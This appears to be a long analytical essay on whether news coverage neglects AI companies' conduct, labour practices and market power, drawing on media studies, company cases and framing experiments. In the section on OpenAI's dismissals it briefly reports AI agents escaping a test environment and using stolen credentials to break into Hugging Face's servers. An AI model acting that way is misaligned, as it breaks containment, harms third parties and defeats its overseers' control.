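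Journalists have assigned AI companies about a third of the responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that coverage ignores them. But an article can hold one party responsible for causing harm and another responsible for fixing it. For example, an article that says Congress must stop OpenAI from releasing unsafe models blames OpenAI but expects Congress to act. If the coder records only one responsible party, it will probably be the government, even when the article is highly critical of the company. The shift towards governments in 2026 could therefore mean that reporters had lost interest in the companies' conduct, or that they had become worried enough about it to ask for laws.

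Some evidence supports the second reading. Among the governance topics CARMA counted, accountability and liability rose from 8 per cent in 2025 to 18 per cent in the first half of 2026. Journalists also wrote about whether the leading developers were keeping their public commitments on safety, which is a clear case of checking conduct.

The accountability frame was rarer before ChatGPT. Zai and colleagues call ethics the rarest of their six frames, but by their own counts public accountability was rarest, with 301 of 6,841 codings, or 4 per cent, against 588 for ethics. Speakers from the courts and the military used the accountability frame in the largest share of their contributions, 15 per cent, but they made only 47 contributions. Politicians used it in 13 per cent, and businesspeople and journalists each in about 4 per cent. If politicians still talk this way, the fight over AI bills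 in Congress in autumn 2026 should have made the frame more common, simply because reporters were quoting more politicians.

### Power, labour and the wrong boxes

For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues started from an existing list of AI risks and added 16 categories for harms that did not fit. One of these, "Structure & Power Risks", appears to be the closest to AI Now's complaint. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly. The team then had GPT-4o label the remaining harms and compared its labels for the original 1,060 with their own, finding that it did badly on structure and power.

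The researchers kept only the categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had found. Six of the twelve broad categories met this threshold, but "structure and power" did not. The study therefore reports how often newspapers write about extinction, privacy and the environment, but not how often they write about power. Journalists had nonetheless written enough about power for two readers to notice a pattern in a sample.

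A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), switched to a list of seven risk domains from researchers at MIT, and GPT-4o matched the human labels far better. The most common domain was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 37.3 per cent of the American articles that described any harm. This domain includes the concentration of power in a few hands, but also inequality, worse jobs, damage to culture, and pollution. An article about data centres using too much water and an article about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI would both go into it, so the domain is too broad to be used to answer the critics' question.

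The study also shows that scrutiny of corporate power can appear under unexpected categories, such as "Discrimination & Toxicity". Right-leaning American outlets wrote a lot about misuse and discrimination, and their examples included the claim that AI companies build models with left-wing views. One example was Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of America's founders as people of colour. Whether or not the complaint is fair, it passes the test for a company-level question, because Google could have tuned the product differently.

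Vicsek and colleagues used a category that comes closer. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 per cent of the articles they studied, and were the second most common kind of criticism after technical shortcomings. The *Washington Post* raised them more often than the *New York Times*. The share is substantial, but it would include an article that regretted the lack of an AI law without mentioning any company.

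CARMA's 2026 report has the most direct count because it gives monopoly power its own category. Monopoly power accounted for 9 per cent of the objections to AI in the articles, slightly more than military use or privacy, at 8 per cent each, and three times as much as bias. Job losses accounted for 13 per cent, and a vague category of "ethical concerns" for 32 per cent. Objections to AI companies' market power are therefore a regular part of the coverage, but they make up a minority of all objections, which are a minority of the coverage.

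Labour is harder to assess. Only five of the 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned mass job losses, even though people had been predicting them for years. By 2026 job losses were a major theme. But a story about AI replacing accountants is mostly about the technology or the accountants' employer. It doesn't cover how OpenAI or Google treats the contractors who label its data, or whether the company lets its staff criticise it. None of these studies has a category for AI companies' treatment of their own workers, so their counts can't show whether reporters neglect the subject.

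Several studies count how often news coverage names AI companies. CARMA found that OpenAI received 22 per cent of company-focused coverage in 2025 and Anthropic received 4 per cent, while Altman received a third of the attention given to AI leaders. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's share rose to 17 per cent, second only to OpenAI's 21. CARMA attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and the military use of its models.

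Those disputes were about Anthropic's conduct, specifically what it would let its customers do. But CARMA treats the result as a public relations success, in which the company's "good guy" image finally worked in its favour. So Anthropic's fourfold rise in mentions came with at least as much admiration as scrutiny. The visibility of xAI, Musk's company, rose from 4 to 6 per cent while its coverage grew noticeably more negative because of trouble over its chatbot Grok. Looking at names and tone together helps a little, but finding out whether reporters had checked a company's claims would require reading the articles.

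None of these studies compares AI companies with banks, drug makers or oil companies of similar size, so the nine per cent of objections that concern monopoly power might be unusually low or typical for a large industry.

### Causes and readers

The dates of the samples allow a rough test of the claim that talk of doom pushes accountability out of the news. The articles that Zai and colleagues collected end less than two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and apocalyptic stories were rare in those years. If fear of extinction were the main reason for thin coverage of accountability, accountability stories should have been common then. But Zai and colleagues found that apocalyptic and accountability frames each made up about 4 per cent of the total. Something else was keeping accountability coverage scarce, perhaps reporters' reliance on company announcements, which Brennen and colleagues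 had already noticed in 2018, or the difficulty of getting documents and inside sources.

The optimistic side of the debate may also help explain the lack of attention to AI companies. Progress stories made up more than a third of the coverage, and a reporter explaining how AI helps doctors has little reason to ask who owns it. This would support the critics' view that judging technology by its benefits distracts from the companies, but it would put the blame on AI's boosters.

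Zai and colleagues' coders marked more than four frames per article on average, so the researchers could have tested whether these frames keep accountability out of the same article. They analysed which speakers favoured which frames but did not report which frames appeared together.

Article counts are even weaker evidence about readers. In most of these studies, a front-page investigation counts the same as a short item about a new product, though the investigation may reach a hundred times as many people and lead to a hearing. The samples may also be missing some of the best investigations. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge for their reporting are probably underrepresented.

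The coverage readers see also depends on their newspaper. In 2021 and 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* published twice as many favourable AI articles as unfavourable ones, while the *Washington Post*'s were mostly unfavourable. And people can draw their own conclusions. CARMA surveyed both the public and the press, and found that respondents' trust in AI rose while coverage became more negative. Sanchis thinks people were increasingly relying on their own experience of using AI.

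## Cases of conduct, labour and market concentration

We can't tell from article counts whether reporters are missing anything important, because that depends on what there is to report. Recent events have raised questions about particular companies on all three of the critics' subjects: conduct, labour and market power.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme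 manager on its safety team. Did OpenAI punish them for working closely with outsiders, or for breaking rules it would have enforced against anybody?

OpenAI's first statement accused the three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information. After the researchers published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

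The researchers gave a separate explanation for each person. Korbak had been METR's technical contact and says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still read a model's reasoning and look for signs of bad behaviour. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove this access, but it had not done so. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news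 site.

Employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that it has nothing to show. The researchers give far more detail, but they are describing their own conduct, and Korbak's account of the reason rests on a conversation. Even if he remembers it correctly, he could have had the job of talking to METR and still have sent it something without permission. The letter concedes that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way. That makes a deliberate breach less likely and a sudden dismissal harder to defend, but a manager could also honestly have thought that Korbak had overstepped.

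OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the rules that applied in August and explaining whether it had dismissed anyone else for similar breaches. If a bank dismissed the employee who dealt with its auditors, hardly anyone would start by asking whether banks are good or bad, but the argument over whether AI is dangerous lets people judge OpenAI's dismissals without knowing the facts. Those who fear AI can treat the dismissals as proof that OpenAI is hiding something, and those who think the fears are overblown can conclude that it got rid of some activists, without either group finding out what Korbak sent to METR.

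### Who can redact an evaluator's report

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access. On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access to the company.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving METR staff this kind of access. It explained that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, correctly reported that the company would not be able to silence the six evaluators because it had no veto over their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain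 sensitive findings.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much the power to redact matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

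METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from AI's contribution to the research. Boosters and doomers would both want to know how reliable these findings are, but neither can examine most of the evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and technology committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day that he saw the case for not publishing trade secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee that would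 read them in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning added to the concern that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ, and two have described theirs publicly: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

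| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access like an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
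| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether there are redactions and whether its findings depend on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part. It covers Transluce's computing and equipment costs but pays it nothing else. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management, but nobody outside the organisation will read them. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

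Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. That is a real safeguard, but readers learn little from it if they don't know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

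Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

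Wider access would not satisfy everyone. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged both strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies and the fact that it shares a research centre with some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. Gyges also objects that all of METR's authority comes from Anthropic, which could take it back. This is harder to fix, but a law could give evaluators powers that the company can't revoke, which is one reason the details of the bills in Congress matter.

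Mowshowitz fears AI as much as almost anyone who writes about it, but he still thought OpenAI deserved credit for voluntarily letting in good evaluators, as well as blame for falling short of Altman's promise. An investor who expects AI to cure cancer could judge the programme in the same way, because the pledge and the terms are both public and comparing them doesn't require a view about AI.

### "AI takes jobs" and "an employer cut jobs"

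*Fortune* reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Because the count relies on companies' own explanations, it would presumably include the 4,000 jobs cut at Block whether or not Dorsey's account of them was accurate.

It is also small beside ordinary job losses. Over those 42 months it averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month. Even if every attributed layoff was American, the share would be about 0.3 per cent. The share is larger in the tally kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, because that tally covers only cuts that companies announce. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts on Challenger's list, or between 4 and 5 per cent.

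Employers have given different explanations to different audiences. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, it told staff in a memo that AI was transformative. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to company culture. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers on its layoff forms whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies that had filed the forms, including Amazon, had ticked the box for automation.

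Incentives probably explain some of this. An employer that blames AI sounds modern to investors, and Block's share price jumped after it did so. Giving the same reason on a state form could bring awkward attention from politicians and unions. The announcements may therefore overstate the role of AI while the forms understate it, with the truth somewhere in the wide gap between them.

Surveys that don't name the respondents avoid some of these pressures. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only 1 per cent of service firms in its region said they had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, compared with 10 per cent a year earlier. That evidence is old, since AI has become much better at office work. Oxford Economics, whose report on overhiring Angelo cited in the story about Block, suspected that some companies were dressing up layoffs as good news.

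A company may truthfully say that AI is replacing workers and later find that relying on it was a mistake. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, boasted that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had cut costs too far and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. "AI took 700 jobs" would have been a fair headline in 2024, but Klarna chose to rely on the chatbot before it was good enough.

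Counting layoffs also misses an effect that may matter more. A company can stop hiring junior staff because its existing staff get more done with AI. Nobody is dismissed, so executives have nothing to explain and Goldman's count stays the same. Doubting companies' explanations for layoffs is therefore no reason to conclude that AI has had little effect on work.

Asking whether AI is good or bad reduces all this to a count of jobs lost and gained. Goldman also estimates gains, putting construction work tied to data centres at 319,000 jobs above its trend. Governments need such counts to plan training and benefits. But a marketing manager who has lost a job is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas, and the count leaves out the employer's choices. Even if AI can do the work, an employer can still choose whether to dismiss people, retrain them, shorten everyone's week or wait for some to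 retire.

### The people who label the data

Companies need people to write examples for AI models, mark answers as good or bad, and flag text and images that a model should refuse to produce. They usually hire these workers through contractors, often in low-wage countries.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's arrangement with Sama, a contractor in Kenya. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that Sama's workers had read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise them. Perrigo found that OpenAI's contract set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The workers told *TIME* that they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed these figures, saying that workers were expected to read 70 passages and could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that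 the $12.50 also covered managers, buildings and other costs. OpenAI told *TIME* that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care.

OpenAI wanted the filter to make its chatbot safer, and someone who asked only whether ChatGPT was good or bad for the public would rightly count that in its favour. But another firm, or OpenAI itself with a stricter contract, could have bought the same labels on better terms for the workers, so the pay is a question about the company. Defenders of such contracts argue that the jobs pay better than local alternatives, and Sama claimed to have lifted more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Sama's claim may well be true, but it does not explain why so little of the $12.50 reached the people who did the reading.

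Content moderators, who remove abusive posts from social media, do similar work and may suffer the same harm. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya who had worked for the same contractor. A psychiatrist assessed them for a lawsuit and found severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 per cent. The moderators volunteered for the assessment and were suing, so we can't infer from the figure how common the disorder is among moderators in general. The figure is still very high for people who had left the job at least a year earlier.

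Pay and job insecurity are also issues in rich countries and for highly qualified people. In September 2025 *WIRED* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that hired people to check answers from Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some had master's degrees or doctorates. GlobalLogic paid its own raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other agencies got $18 to $22 for the same work. Google responded that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their conditions. By contrast, Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train models, said in 2025 that it was paying an average of more than $85 an hour.

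The claim that data work is exploitative is too simple now, and may never have been quite true. But developers repeatedly pass responsibility to their contractors. OpenAI pointed to Sama and Google to GlobalLogic, and both described the contracts accurately. The developer still sets the price, the deadline and the kind of material, which largely determine what the contractor can offer workers. A reporter who wants to know how a laboratory treats its workers therefore has to look at companies most readers have never heard of.

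A change in ownership can also affect these jobs. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a labelling company that also worked for Meta's competitors. Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale, and within weeks Scale laid off about 200 employees and ended contracts with 500 contractors. The deal between the companies caused these losses, rather than any improvement in AI's ability to do the work.

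### Who controls the chips, the clouds and the models

Building and selling advanced AI takes specialised chips, data centres full of them, and models. A few companies lead at each stage, and some lead at several. The estimates below come from the research group Epoch AI, the market analysts TrendForce and Synergy Research Group, and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

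| Stage | Leaders | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | Nvidia | More than 60% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, January 2026) |
| Making chips to order | TSMC, of Taiwan | About 70% of revenue (TrendForce, 2025) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% of revenue (Synergy, third quarter of 2025) |
| Language models for businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% of spending (Menlo Ventures, 2025) |

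Market shares alone understate how close the companies are, because suppliers also own parts of their customers. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, in which OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon, already one of Anthropic's biggest backers, pledged $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026 as part of a $110 billion round in which Nvidia put up $30 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic, the industry's two best-known rivals, therefore share Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon as large investors.

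Staff at America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three earlier partnerships of this kind, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and published their findings in January 2025. The cloud companies had received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. The staff thought such deals could make it harder for developers to switch, give the investors sensitive information, and leave other companies short of computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

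Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up and requires it to spend $8 billion of that on the investor's cloud. The investor gets shares and $8 billion in sales. Rival cloud companies can compete for only the remaining $2 billion, even if they would have been cheaper. The start-up might accept happily, because it needs the computing power and has few other ways to pay for it. The deal can therefore be good for both sides and still weaken competition.

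In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. In its view, Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not since gained control of it. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In July 2025 its cloud inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using its stronger powers against both companies.

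Market concentration could matter whether AI turns out well or badly. If AI brings cheap medicine and faster science, a handful of suppliers could keep much of the gain by charging high prices, and could decide which hospitals or countries get access first. If it brings accidents, a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of businesses at once. In both cases, a government that relies on three companies for its software may hesitate to punish any of them.

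Whether people think AI is good or bad does affect what they want done about market concentration. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe may prefer few developers, because officials can inspect three laboratories more easily than three hundred, and because nobody can recall a dangerous model once the public has downloaded it. Someone who expects mostly benefits will usually want more sellers and lower prices. Competition can also make conduct worse. Anthropic justified its redactions by the risk of speeding up its rivals, an argument that a monopolist could not have used. Anyone who wants to break up the large firms therefore ought to have an answer for people worried about a race.

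### Cheap models and new rivals

The market is less settled than the table suggests, and its 2023 leader, OpenAI, lost customers faster than monopolists usually do. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had half of business spending on language models that year and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had 12 per cent. Anthropic took the lead within two years, and Google's share tripled over the same period.

Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model underneath it cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its products. That October Brian Chesky, who runs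 Airbnb, said the company relied heavily on a model from Alibaba because it was good, fast and cheap. Menlo estimated that open models made up only 11 per cent of business use in 2025, down from 19 per cent the year before, though more American companies have adopted Chinese models since then.

In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case because Google now faced rivals with the money and technology to compete. But he also banned Google from signing exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, its AI app, so that it couldn't use its search monopoly to win the generative AI market.

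Most of this competition is between makers of models. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's chips, a business that downloads a free model often runs it in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI with money and computing power from Amazon and Google. Google and Amazon now design their own chips, which puts some pressure on Nvidia but also extends the reach of two companies already in the table. Anyone trying to show that AI is or isn't a monopoly has to say which stage they mean.

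### What the cases mean for the charge of neglect

Major news organisations reported nearly all of this, so it is false to claim that the press ignores the conduct of AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the OpenAI dismissals, and within days *Fortune*, the Associated Press, CBS News (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and NPR (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*) had covered them. A month later, NPR checked Altman's promise against OpenAI's terms, which is the kind of scrutiny that critics ask for. *TIME*, the *Guardian* and *WIRED* published investigations about the data workers.

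Most critics would settle for the weaker claim that there is too little of this reporting and that it soon disappears. The cases are only indirect evidence for that. Reporters seem to have covered the OpenAI dismissals largely because the three people dismissed worked on safety, and because the dismissals came months after a frightening incident and weeks after Coxon's resignation. ABC News ran the story as a dispute over AI risks. Fear of AI helped to get a workplace dispute into the news, as the theory of complementarity predicts. Google's raters and the contractors who lost their work at Scale had no such advantage. We would have to count the stories to find out whether they got less coverage for that reason.

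Cases like these can't settle how much coverage there is, because a search for misconduct at AI companies finds only what somebody reported. It will therefore always seem to show that reporters are doing their job. A list of good investigations also can't show what share of the coverage they make up, since 50 would be 5% of 1,000 articles but only 0.005% of a million. Researchers are also more likely to have heard of cases at famous companies, so the list above leans towards OpenAI, Google and Meta and probably misses smaller firms that behave worse.

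Some of what the public doesn't know about these companies is unrelated to editors' choices. Reporters could describe METR's assessment of Anthropic and mention the redactions, but they could not report the redacted evidence.

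## Experiments on headlines, wording and blame

Even if journalists neglect AI companies, readers may still worry about them. Critics claim that good-or-bad coverage makes readers worry less about these companies. Experiments are a good way to test this because researchers assign the reading at random, so the groups should differ only in what they read. Several teams have tested parts of the claim, or something close to it.

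### Catastrophe headlines and worry about present harms

The distraction hypothesis, that talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, has attracted the most attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

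In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of the story, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in newspapers' writing styles would not affect the results.

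Everyone then answered questions about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February the main question was how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later thought people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked about those separately. In June they asked all three questions.

People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should also have become less concerned about present harms. The table compares their answers about present harms with those of the control group.

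| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Are they likely within ten years? | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Are they likely within ten years? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
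| How significant would they be? | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at that threshold three or four would have passed by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards to compensate.

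Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one from February is significant after the adjustment. In February, reading about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could also cause present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. The theory of complementarity predicts this, although the effect was weaker in June, when it could have been due to chance.

The drop of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the critics. It missed the threshold by a thousandth, so it shouldn't be dismissed. But the larger June experiment found a small rise, and in May the same headlines seemed to make people think present harms more likely. Only the May experiment had British participants, so there may be a real effect in Britain that the June sample could not show.

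The June experiment probably did not fail to find an effect simply because it was too small. A change of +0.11 with an unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. If catastrophe headlines did make present harms seem less significant to these Americans, the drop was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

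The only evidence of distraction comes from the question about significance, which is the least reliable of the three. People rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. Few of them probably think that losing control of AI for good would matter no more than biased software, so doubts about whether it would happen may have affected their answers.

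This is good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as people usually state it. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about companies, because the "present harms" in this research were things AI does, such as spreading misinformation or eliminating jobs. Someone can become very worried about job losses without wondering whether Jack Dorsey had to dismiss two-fifths of Block's staff. The researchers did ask some people about AI policy and a petition for responsible AI development, which are a little closer to the companies, but they didn't use those answers to test for distraction. Talk of extinction could make people less curious about who is responsible for a harm without making them less worried about the harm itself.

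Critics complain about the argument between boosters and doomers, but each group in these experiments saw only one side of it. Participants read the headlines once and answered immediately. They were paid to take part on the survey site Prolific, where people probably read more carefully than they do when scrolling past the news on a phone.

The experiments also could not measure how catastrophe headlines affect the news agenda, because the headlines didn't take the place of other stories, as they would on a front page. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

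### Good news, bad news and support for regulation

One experiment on positive and negative messages about AI did ask about companies. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The positive text explained how AI can save energy, mainly in buildings, and the negative one said that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

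People then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. Without any text, they leaned slightly towards thinking AI would be good for the environment (8.5). Good news raised this by 20.5 points and bad news lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies started much higher (41.7). Bad news raised it by 5.4 points and good news lowered it by 4.2.

A plain good-or-bad message can influence what people want done about AI companies, but the effect is about a fifth as large as the effect on their view of the technology. The alarming text made people slightly more supportive of regulating the industry, which counts against the critics' view that alarm protects it. If anything, good news had that protective effect, which fits the earlier suspicion that stories of progress do more than stories of doom to keep companies out of trouble.

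Neither effect is well established. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and got P values of 0.027 for bad news and 0.069 for good. The usual two-sided test would double both, and the bad-news result would just miss the 0.05 threshold. The two texts also covered different subjects, since one was about heating and cooling buildings and the other was about AI in general. Nobody read about a company's conduct, such as hiding how much electricity its data centres used, so we can't tell how much more a story like that would have changed people's minds.

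### The napkin and the candle

There is more direct support for Leo Marx's argument that people stop asking who made a decision when a sentence leaves the decision-maker out. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, had 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. In one version, she "had ignited the napkin" and toppled the candle. In the other, the napkin had ignited and the candle had toppled. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

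Students who read the version with Mrs Smith as the subject blamed her more, 4.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 against $689. Another 179 students read that an independent panel had already ruled on how much Mrs Smith was to blame, but the wording still changed the average payment by $153.

Their last experiment, which involved a company, was about the 2004 Super Bowl, when Justin Timberlake tore Janet Jackson's costume on live television. The 589 participants read either that Timberlake tore the costume or that it tore, and some also watched the video. The wording affected blame even among those who watched it. People who read that the costume tore gave Timberlake 30 per cent of the blame and chance 43 per cent, while those who read that he tore it gave Timberlake 39 per cent and chance 34 per cent.

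This is close to what Marx had in mind, because when the sentence left out the person, more of the event seemed to have just happened. The American broadcasting regulator had tried to fine the television network CBS $550,000, so Fausey and Boroditsky also asked readers how much CBS should have paid. The wording made no difference to the amount. Changing the verb affected only how readers judged the man who was its subject, and they did not shift the blame to the company behind the broadcast.

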